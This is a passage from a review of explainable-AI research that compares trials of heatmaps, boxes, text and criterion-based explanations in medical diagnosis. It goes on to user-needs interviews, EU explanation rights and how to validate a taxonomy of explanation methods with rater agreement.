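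Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-radiologists, while radiologists distrust typical X-rays shown with low confidence. However, the explanations changed along with the confidence. At high confidence the boxes were tight and the typical X-rays were classic examples, while at low confidence the boxes were looser and the examples more subtle. A radiologist may have rejected correct advice because the example was poor, regardless of the stated confidence. The label "expert" also needs some care, since 180 of the 220 physicians were still in training.

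ChestAId was fictitious. Radiologists had prepared its suggestions, and three radiologists on the research team produced the boxes and typical X-rays. The trial therefore compares two forms of explanation at their best. It can't measure faithfulness, because there was no model whose reasons the explanations could match. A heatmap from a real network would often be vaguer than a radiologist's box, and the X-ray that a network ranks as most similar to the patient's might resemble it only in contrast.

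The trial also had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either form was better than no explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap. Marking the area of the X-ray that supported the AI's suggestion significantly improved the diagnoses of internal and emergency physicians. It made no significant difference to radiologists, who may already have been too accurate to gain much.

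### Reliance without verification

Physicians in Prinster's trial spent about 19 seconds on the AI's advice when it came with a box and 23 seconds when it came with a typical X-ray. The researchers used a measure they call "simple trust", which is roughly how far a physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. A physician who adopts a suggestion after 10 seconds scores about four times as high as one who adopts it after 40.

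Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues describe this as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could increase over-reliance.

The measure alone can't show that physicians checked less, because the score also rises when they check faster. A box tells the physician where to look, so she may need less time to verify the finding. If boxes had led many physicians to skip the check, more of them should also have followed wrong advice, but the trial found no clear difference there. Over-reliance was still a serious problem with both forms of explanation, since only about a quarter of the diagnoses were correct when the AI was wrong.

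The form of explanation did not significantly affect how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed that it affected their accuracy.

### Text that persuades

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used explanations from a real model. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a text explanation, and with both. For each X-ray, they said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

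One network made all the suggestions, although the participants thought they were working with four different AIs. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. A language model attached to the network wrote each explanation after the network had chosen the finding. It had learned from hospital radiology reports how to describe the evidence for a finding.

Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and a heatmap together. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of all cases with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text was also the form they liked best.

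Adding a heatmap to the text reduced this over-reliance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined information from both. For example, if the text describes a cloudy area at the base of the left lung but the heatmap marks the right shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the suggestion. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

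The effect of an explanation also depended on whether its own content was right. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is different from faithfulness, because a text can describe an X-ray correctly without giving the network's reason. An explanation can also be largely correct when the suggestion is wrong, for instance if it describes a cloudy area accurately but names the wrong cause. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the middle of the ratings, which gives four combinations:

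| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

Explanations helped when they were convincing or revealing. In these cases, participants given both text and a heatmap were 4.5 points more accurate than those given a heatmap alone and 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone. Estimated accuracy with text alone, from the statistical model, was 76.5%, so accuracy with both was about 83.6%. The paper reports the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another, and calls it significant both times.

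When explanations were confusing and misleading, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Explanation quality mattered less with text alone, because participants tended to agree with the AI even when the text was poor. This helped them when the AI was right, so with confusing explanations they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap. With misleading explanations, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they saw text than when they saw no explanation.

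A physician who sees an explanation doesn't know which of the four combinations she is looking at. Developers may be able to help her tell by making explanations more faithful. For example, if a network mistakes a pacemaker wire for a sign of disease, a faithful explanation would point to the wire and reveal the error.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), report a better result for text. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three formats:

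- a diagnosis with little or no reasoning (24 radiologists)
- a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification (30)
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23)

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Neither of the other formats was significantly better than working without AI.

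The 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of getting any diagnosis from the AI. The 7.2-point lead over the plain diagnosis better measures what the reasoning added. Even that may be too high, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it had to reason step by step and in 15 when it didn't. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten, so the one extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

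Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the AI's correctness explained the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. The advantage remained significant when they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. They note that this second check excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Each group had only about 24 people, so it is hard to conclude more than that the reasoning probably helped somewhat.

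The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could find the errors in it, but their data support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top diagnosis on the list in 80.0% of cases and the step-by-step advice in 30.4%. They followed the plain diagnosis in 30.6%, so the reasoning didn't make them any better at rejecting wrong advice than having almost no explanation. It did make them more willing to accept right advice, even when the explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% without it.

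The step-by-step text was probably easier to check than the text in Kayser and colleagues' trial, because a radiologist could compare each step with a case description that already stated many of the findings. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver. The step-by-step text argued that the long blindness pointed to a cancer that had started in the eye. Kayser's participants had to find the evidence on the X-ray themselves, and if they couldn't see it clearly, they had little reason to reject a confidently worded sentence.

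The readers and their tasks also differed. Spitzer's readers were experienced radiologists who wrote their own diagnoses, while Kayser's were less specialised and only judged a finding the AI had already proposed. Neither trial varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Spitzer's trial also shows that the format of a text can matter a great deal. The list of five diagnoses was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning and covered more possibilities, yet radiologists followed it far too readily. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of others. A classification with a single category for "verbal" explanations would not distinguish these two formats.

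### Heatmaps that point to the wrong evidence

A heatmap should give physicians a chance to notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial of this idea by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

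Each clinician first judged two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the researchers deliberately used a biased model. One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's ratings, and the other half also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about two points was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have helped a little with the biased models, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

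Some of these heatmaps highlighted information unrelated to the disease. For patients over 80, they could mark areas of low bone density. Because the heatmaps showed only the location, a clinician could see the problem only by noticing that the red lay over bone, working out that the model might be using bone density as a sign of age, and then deciding that it was giving age too much weight. Rabold and colleagues described this limitation, that highlights don't show a feature's value.

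Jabbour similarly comments that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. The trial therefore suggests that medical knowledge alone is not enough for clinicians to recognize a heatmap as a warning, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a clearer warning.

### Named criteria for dermatologists

Naming what a highlight marks can make it clearer. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that tells melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Its network looks for criteria that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the spot. If it finds at least two criteria for melanoma, it gives that diagnosis. It then lists the criteria in words and outlines where it found each one.

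In the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and the explanation. Chanda and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the clinicians' accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles. It rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. With the explanation it reached 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain.

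The explanations had a clearer effect on attitudes than on accuracy. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the AI by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant. More trust without more accuracy is not obviously an improvement, although Chanda and colleagues present the added trust as a reason clinics might adopt such systems.

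In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the same research group tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. The difference is statistically significant, but on 16 images it amounts to less than half an image per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

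The newer system showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the older one showed every criterion it detected, including doubtful ones. Chanda and colleagues think the long lists may have confused people. If so, shorter explanations worked better, which would fit the "cognitive window" from the game experiments. But the newer classifier was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. Any of these changes could have produced the gain.

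The order of the phases is another problem. Everyone saw the images first without the explanation and then again with it, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues answer that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a second look could help even someone who doesn't remember the first.

The follow-up also tracked eye movements and counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With explanations, dermatologists averaged 16.7 fixations per image when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 when they disagreed. Without explanations, the averages were 14.2 and 19.6. Dermatologists looked less closely when the AI agreed with them, like the lay participants who hurried past suggestions that matched their own view.

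### What explanations add for experts

The AI's advice usually helps physicians much more than the explanation that comes with it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The table gives both effects, in percentage points, for this trial and the others that measured them separately.

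| Participants | Explanation | Gain from AI advice | Further gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | Heatmap | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Hospital clinicians, unbiased AI | Heatmap | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Dermatology clinicians, 2024 | Criteria and regions | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Dermatologists, 2025 | Strongest criterion and region | Not measured | 2.8 |

The figure of 1.5 compares two groups of clinicians. In the other rows, the same people worked with and without the explanation, and only the 2025 gain was significant.

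In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients, sometimes with an AI recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve how well the clinicians' choices matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

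Explanations may be more useful when the signs are hard to see. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Overall, explanations added little benefit beyond the AI's prediction, but they led to a significant improvement on images with mild damage. The box around the broken rib may have helped for the same reason. Six participants are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that an average over all cases can hide a benefit in the difficult ones.

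Expertise had no consistent relationship with how much physicians benefited from explanations. Marked X-rays helped non-radiologists more than radiologists in Gaube's study, but in Prinster's trial the group that benefited depended on the AI's confidence. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from the explanations, while those who rarely practised it became less accurate with them. The 2025 follow-up found no such link, but it measured experience in years rather than by how often clinicians used dermoscopy.

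These results give Finzel's view some support, since physicians with boxes did better than physicians with prototypes when the AI was right. They don't show that a highlight is enough for an expert to validate a decision, because validation includes noticing when the AI is wrong, and physicians did this badly in Prinster's and Jabbour's trials. Some trials can't test whether physicians notice wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, all the AI's advice was correct, so following it blindly would have been the best strategy.

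### No trial of relational rules

None of these trials gave physicians a learned rule like the one for pT3, in which separate conditions refer to the same piece of tissue. The melanoma system comes closest, because it follows a rule that two criteria are enough for the diagnosis, and some of its criteria state a relation, such as "black dots at the edge of the spot".

But dermatologists wrote the list of criteria beforehand. The network learned each criterion as a single label, so it could not pick up other arrangements of dots and lines that matter. In the terms of the logical analysis, its rule is propositional, with the relations hidden inside fixed phrases. The clinicians also always saw the words alongside the outlined regions, so the trials can't show what the words contributed. Chanda and colleagues say they plan to test the components separately.

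Language models, not learned rules, produced the texts in Kayser's and Spitzer's trials. Other recent work with rule-like explanations has not measured diagnoses. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) describes interviews with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. They saw recommendations from an imaginary AI with a flowchart of yes-or-no checks, a table of probabilities, or a sentence on what would have to change for another action to be appropriate. The interviews collected their opinions and suggestions but did not test whether any of the formats improved their decisions.

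In a case like Jabbour's trial, a verbal rule might have an advantage over a heatmap. From the rule "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80", clinicians would learn directly of the fault, which they could only infer from a patch of colour over bone in the heatmaps. This rule doesn't even have to describe a relation between parts of the image. Researchers could test this by showing the rule to half of the clinicians and the heatmap to the rest, then counting how many in each group reject the biased advice.

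## Interviews, surveys and workshops on what audiences need

The trials with lay people and physicians measured how people performed with explanations that researchers had chosen. Researchers can also ask people what they need through interviews, workshops or exercises in ranking mock-ups. This is cheaper than running a trial, and participants may bring up needs that the researchers had not thought of. But people don't always prefer what helps them most, as the experiments with lay participants showed.

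### Twelve cards for lay people

In *Bridging AI Developers and End Users*, Jin, Carpendale and colleagues started from the explanations that existing methods can produce. They reviewed 59 technical papers and sorted the methods by whether they explain a decision with features, with examples, or with rules and decision trees. Building on this work, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) described in *EUCA* eight forms of explanation that people can read without knowing anything about AI. They added four kinds of background information, such as the AI's overall accuracy, and made cards with mock-ups of all twelve.

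The 32 participants were lay people from the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73. They imagined using an AI to price a house, estimate their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or study birds for an exam. Each task had several purposes, such as deciding whether to trust the AI, resolving a disagreement with it, or learning from it. The researchers first asked whether participants wanted an explanation. Participants then picked and ranked the cards they found most useful for each purpose, and could combine or redraw them.

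The table shows what six of the forms were good for and the main difficulty with each. Jin and colleagues use the term "counterfactual example" for a near miss with the differences highlighted.

| Form | Purposes it suited | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (bars or highlights) | Checking a decision | People mistook the weights for causes |
| Similar example | Checking a decision, building trust | Confusing if the examples had different labels |
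| Typical example | Checking a decision, finding bias | Most people took it for a similar example |
| Near miss | Telling similar classes apart, improving an outcome | Some people did not understand it |
| Rule | Learning, writing reports, talking to others | Hard to read if long, imprecise if short |
| Decision tree | Comparing outcomes | Confusing even with only two features |

The other two forms were plots showing how the prediction changes with one feature or with two. Participants used the one-feature plot to look for ways to improve an outcome, but only a few could read the two-feature plot correctly.

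Participants included feature attribution in 143 of 248 selections and understood it at once. It also misled some of them. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction, and concluded that changing their diet would help more than going to the gym every day. Feature attribution only shows which features the model relied on, and these may be correlated with diabetes without causing it.

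Typical examples, the simplest kind of prototype, did not get a fair test because few people realised the examples were meant to be typical. One woman who did wanted to compare the typical patient with herself to judge whether the AI would work for people like her. The others treated the examples as cases that happened to resemble their own, so a hospital that shows a typical pT3 scan should probably label it clearly as typical.

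Reactions to near misses depended on the task. One participant who wanted to raise the price of a house found the near miss the only useful card, because it showed what to change. In the bird task, one participant found the highlighted difference easy to remember but worried about confusing the two species and remembering the wrong one. The same risk applies to a student who sees a pT2 scan next to a pT3 scan before she knows either well.

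Some participants did not want an explanation, especially when the AI's answer matched their own. One said a layperson couldn't judge medical reasoning, so a figure for the AI's accuracy would be enough. When participants did want an explanation, they usually combined several cards, and in 83% of responses they said the combination met their purpose. Many wanted words and pictures together, which fits Finzel's high ranking of such combinations.

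Jin and colleagues warn against choosing a form of explanation by these counts alone. They had made up the content of the cards, the tasks were fictional, and a few participants picked a card because it mentioned a certain feature, whatever its form.

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) avoided the last problem by interviewing people who already used an AI. The 20 participants used Merlin, an app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Researchers showed them mock-ups of explanations for Merlin's answers. The participants were more interested in information they could act on than in technical details. For example, they hoped to get better at recognising birds themselves and to learn how to give the app better photographs. They preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, as a person's explanation might.

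### Starting from the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question, and so describe needs by what people ask. From a review of existing methods, they compiled a bank of questions in nine categories. Three categories cover the AI's training data, output and performance. The other six cover these questions:

- how the system works in general
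- why it made this prediction
- why it did not make a different one
- what would happen if the input changed in a certain way
- what would have to change for a different prediction
- what could change without affecting the prediction

They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about the questions that users of their AI products ask. The interviews yielded 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 included questions about how the AI changes over time, what its terms mean and what experience other people have had with it.

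The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" as the most important questions, and repeatedly put performance last. They thought users struggle to interpret accuracy figures and would check the AI's work regardless. Yet most lay people in Jin's study asked about accuracy when deciding whether to trust an AI. The practitioners may have misjudged their users, or people who use business software every day may need such figures less.

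Several practitioners found that highlighting explains "why" but not "why not". One had tried LIME on a system that predicts which clothes will sell. LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason it would sell badly, but it could not show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

The table applies this approach to the colon example. It largely follows the mapping by Liao and colleagues, simplified to four forms. Their question bank has nothing about typical cases, so the fourth row is an addition.

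| Question | Highlight | Prototype | Near miss | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why pT3? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Why pT3 and not pT2? | Only if made for this contrast | Partly, with a typical pT2 scan | Yes | Partly |
| What if the tumour did not touch the fat? | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| What does a typical pT3 scan look like? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How does the classifier recognise pT3 in general? | No | Partly | No | Yes |

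Rules answer the most questions and highlights the fewest, which agrees with Finzel's order of expressiveness. But a pathologist who only asks "why pT3?" and sees the reason at a glance gains nothing from a form of explanation that answers three more questions. The answers in the last column also assume that the rule is faithful, which a surrogate rule may not be.

A single question can have several suitable answers. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) includes a guide for product teams that matches each question with methods for answering it. For "why", the guide lists key features, rules and similar cases, though Liao and colleagues stress that these are only suggestions.

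They tried the process with a team building an AI that predicts unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One of them, who had worked with AI a great deal, contributed 12. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what had helped other patients with the same risk profile, and which algorithm and training data the system used. She would have needed more than one form of explanation, because a heatmap or a rule might answer the first question, but the second calls for similar cases and the third for documentation.

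### Users and specialists in finance

*Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use AI advice at work with specialists who build or oversee such systems. The users were three underwriters at a business lender and three consultants at a car insurer, where the AI helps detect fraudulent claims. The researchers prepared four or five designs for each of four types of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals, similar and contrasting cases, and rules. The users compared the designs of each type in pairs and rated every design from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

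The specialists took part in a workshop. They were two consultants who build explainable AI, a compliance officer and a developer. For each type of explanation, every specialist divided an imaginary 100 dollars among the designs according to how much they valued them.

Maathuis and colleagues conclude that users preferred short or visual explanations, such as a few rules or a plot of the risk compared with similar cases. Specialists often favoured fuller versions, such as a complete decision tree instead of a few rules. For similar cases, though, specialists were the ones who wanted concise tables.

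The scores support this contrast better for similar cases than for rules. With similar cases, the specialists gave an average of $47.50 to a design that came last in both groups of users. With rules, they gave an average of $32.50 to a design that users ranked last or joint last, and $31.25 to the one that users ranked first or joint first. A $1.25 difference between averages from four people is no evidence that specialists want fuller rules.

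Nobody ranked the types of explanation against each other, so the study doesn't show whether underwriters would rather have rules or feature importance. In a rough comparison based on the ratings from the insurer, the designs of each of the four types averaged between 3.7 and 3.8, while the best and worst designs within a type were about one point apart. With only three raters, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the quality of a design matters more to users than whether it shows rules, cases or features.

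In 10 of 24 cases, a participant's preferred design was not the one they had given the highest total rating. Preference correlated more strongly with ease of use (about 0.5 in both companies) than with usefulness (0.3 and 0.2). Maathuis and colleagues point out that users found most designs fairly useful, which left little variation to correlate with preference. Still, a company that chooses a design by employee preference alone may get the explanation that is easiest to use rather than the one that best helps employees find mistakes.

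Some workshop participants noted that the feature importance designs showed only factors that raised the risk, and worried that users might therefore accept a negative result without questioning it. Before the designs existed, a separate panel of seven experts had rated goals for explanations on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave 1.8 to helping people understand how to change a decision, 1.5 to reducing over-reliance and 1.3 to being concise.

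Two more studies of finance found that needs depend on a person's role. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities, who disagreed about how far the duty to explain should extend. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions for using a system, and ease of understanding as the factor that decides whether people adopt it.

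### People affected by a decision

Someone a bank has turned down may care more about getting a different answer than about checking the AI. In Jin's study, people who wanted a better price or a lower risk of diabetes looked for features they could change and ignored those they couldn't, such as age. They often assumed without evidence that changing a feature named in the explanation would change the outcome in real life. An explanation for this audience should make clear whether it describes the model or gives advice.

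European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation. In Case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the systems that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2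 December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices, as a tissue classifier normally would be.

### Finzel's audiences and the purpose of an explanation

Finzel assigns highlights mainly to experts and expects novices to need more detailed, verbal explanations. Lay people in Jin's study often chose feature attributions and understood them easily, which seems to contradict her. But Jin and colleagues had picked tasks that people could do with common sense, so the features were familiar things such as exercise, traffic signs or a bird's belly. Finzel is concerned about a student who cannot name the tissue highlighted in red.

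The bird exam is closer to that student's situation. Participants who wanted to learn asked for many kinds of explanation, and some valued written rules because words are more exact than a picture. This partly supports Finzel's view of novices, but several participants found even a tiny decision tree confusing, so more detail does not always help a learner.

Finzel expects experts to need less detail, while Schmid and Wrede take the opposing view. The findings fit Finzel's expectation better. The underwriters and insurance consultants liked concise designs. One IBM practitioner could not imagine busy doctors interrupting their work to read about an AI. Another, who worked on a clinical decision tool, said doctors dislike explanations that only present the system's reasoning, because they already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around that choice.

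Rules can also be short. Of the rule designs, underwriters and consultants liked a small set of rules best, and even the pT3 rule fits on one line. So a preference for short explanations is not evidence that highlights are enough for experts.

One person can need different forms of explanation at different times, which is the harder problem for any fixed list of audiences. A participant in Jin's study praised highlights for learning to recognise a bird, but rejected them when the AI disagreed with their own answer and asked for precise text instead. Similarly, a pathologist may want only a quick highlight for a routine pT3 label, but a full rule or a near miss when the label surprises her. The IBM practitioners named many other influences, including how critical the decision is, how much time there is and whether the user is new to the system. Liao and colleagues conclude that needs are difficult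 to define in advance and that sorting people by role may not be enough. The Bamberg dialogue system partly avoids this problem by letting users ask for the detail they want.

### What people cannot tell an interviewer

Mock-ups, like the hand-made boxes in Prinster's X-ray trial, are not based on how a real model reached its decision, so participants can't learn from them how blurred or unfaithful a real explanation might be.

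People's requests also depend on what they have seen before. The IBM practitioners recalled only three user questions about "what if" and similar changes, but few commercial products offered such explanations at the time. Several saw uses for the idea when they considered it. One thought that supply chain managers could test how different scenarios affect cost.

For the same reason, these studies don't show how much people would value rules that state relations. The example rule in *EUCA* combines high blood sugar with being overweight, and the financial designs explained decisions about data in tables. Participants could not choose a rule like "tumour touches fat" over a heatmap of the same scan, so their preferences neither support nor undermine the claim that pathologists or students need such a rule.

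## How to validate a taxonomy against user needs

A hospital could use Finzel's scheme as a buying guide by looking up its audience and choosing a method recommended for that audience, but it would first want to know whether anyone had checked the scheme. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computers, have developed general methods for building and checking taxonomies, but these help much more with building a taxonomy than with finding out whether it serves its users.

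### Building until nothing changes

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, in which every object has exactly one value per dimension. Finzel's scope axis meets this definition only if "mixed" counts as a third value beside "local" and "global". Her expressiveness axis meets it only after someone divides it into values such as low, medium and high.

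The designer first decides who will use the taxonomy and for what, then uses this to derive a "meta-characteristic", a general property that every dimension has to follow from. For example, a taxonomy of computers for buyers who care about processing power would cover processors and memory. One for buyers who care about what they can do with a computer would cover its user interface and how many programs it can run at once.

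The meta-characteristic for explanations could be what the person receiving one can learn about the model. The two readers who disagreed about ProtoPNet's scope would then have to consider what a pathologist learns from the screen, and could ignore how the network stores its prototypes.

The designer then works in rounds. In some she examines objects and groups their common features into dimensions, and in others she thinks of a dimension and looks for objects that fit it. She stops when the taxonomy meets eight objective and five subjective conditions. The objective ones include that she has examined all the objects or a representative sample, the last round added no dimension, and every value applies to at least one object. The subjective ones are that the taxonomy is concise, able to tell objects apart, comprehensive, easy to extend, and explanatory. Nickerson and colleagues give a worked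 example in which a taxonomy of mobile applications reached seven dimensions after six rounds and 15 applications.

Finzel's scheme would need at least one more round. Her summary lists no method as purely global, so the designer would have to find one or drop that value. Seven methods from a single research project are also unlikely to be a representative sample.

But a designer could satisfy every condition without speaking to a pathologist. Nickerson and colleagues consider the subjective conditions necessary but not sufficient for a useful taxonomy. The only sufficient condition they offer is that a taxonomy is useful if others use it, which they admit is circular.

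### How rarely designers check their taxonomies

Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch (2019), in *Because Your Taxonomy Is Worth It*, reviewed 306 articles and found that information-systems researchers rarely evaluate their taxonomies and have no consistent way of doing so. In 2020, they reached a similar conclusion about evaluation criteria from a sample of 446 articles.

*An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 articles, of which 56 (34%) evaluated a taxonomy. The most common evaluation method, at 58%, was to illustrate the taxonomy with real objects, while expert interviews made up only 9%. Among the 160 articles that built a taxonomy, 77% used the method by Nickerson and colleagues, but only 22% reported the whole process clearly enough for others to follow.

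Software engineering taxonomies are often poorly validated too. Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, cite a review in which about 34% had no validation and another 46% had only a demonstration that they could be used.

Placing examples in a taxonomy shows that it can accommodate the examples its designers chose. Finzel does this with her seven methods, but her placements don't show whether other people would classify the methods the same way or whether the recommended audiences benefit.

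Kundisch and colleagues expanded the original method to 18 steps and added 26 recommendations. Designers should set goals for the evaluation before they start building, and decide what result would count as success. Kundisch and colleagues list describing, identifying, classifying, analysing and clustering objects as evaluation goals. Designers should test the taxonomy on new objects whenever possible, with people who did not help to build it. Finzel's scheme also recommends methods for particular audiences, so it needs further tests.

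There is no standard set of measures for such tests. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, found that the literature lacked validation, standardisation and documentation, and that user studies often neglected the explanatory parts of a system. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar about evaluation at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Speith presented preliminary results there from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 different properties for evaluating explainable AI.

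Tests of agreement, coverage, ordering and prediction would cover the main claims of a taxonomy that sorts methods, ranks them and assigns them to audiences. The first two can use measures that Kaplan and colleagues propose for taxonomies in general. The other two require experiments with users.

### Agreement between raters

Two people with the same instructions should put a method in the same place. Suppose two raters from outside Finzel's group separately sort 40 methods, none of them among her seven, by expressiveness. They agree on 30, which are on the diagonal of this table:

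| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| A: medium | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| A: high | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 10 | 40 |

Agreement of 75% sounds good, but the raters would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater used each category. In the example,

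pₑ = (16 · 14 + 14 · 16 + 10 · 10) / 40² ≈ 0.34

so κ = (0.75 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.62. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance.

Kaplan and colleagues mention two conventions for judging such values. One counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement and the other requires more than 0.80, so this result meets only the first. It is also imprecise, since with 40 methods the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.82. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 170 methods.

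Plain kappa counts a disagreement between low and medium the same as one between low and high. All ten disagreements in the table are between neighbouring categories, and a weighted kappa that gives half credit for these comes to 0.70. Weighting is fairer for an ordered scale, but the researchers should choose which version to use before they see the ratings.

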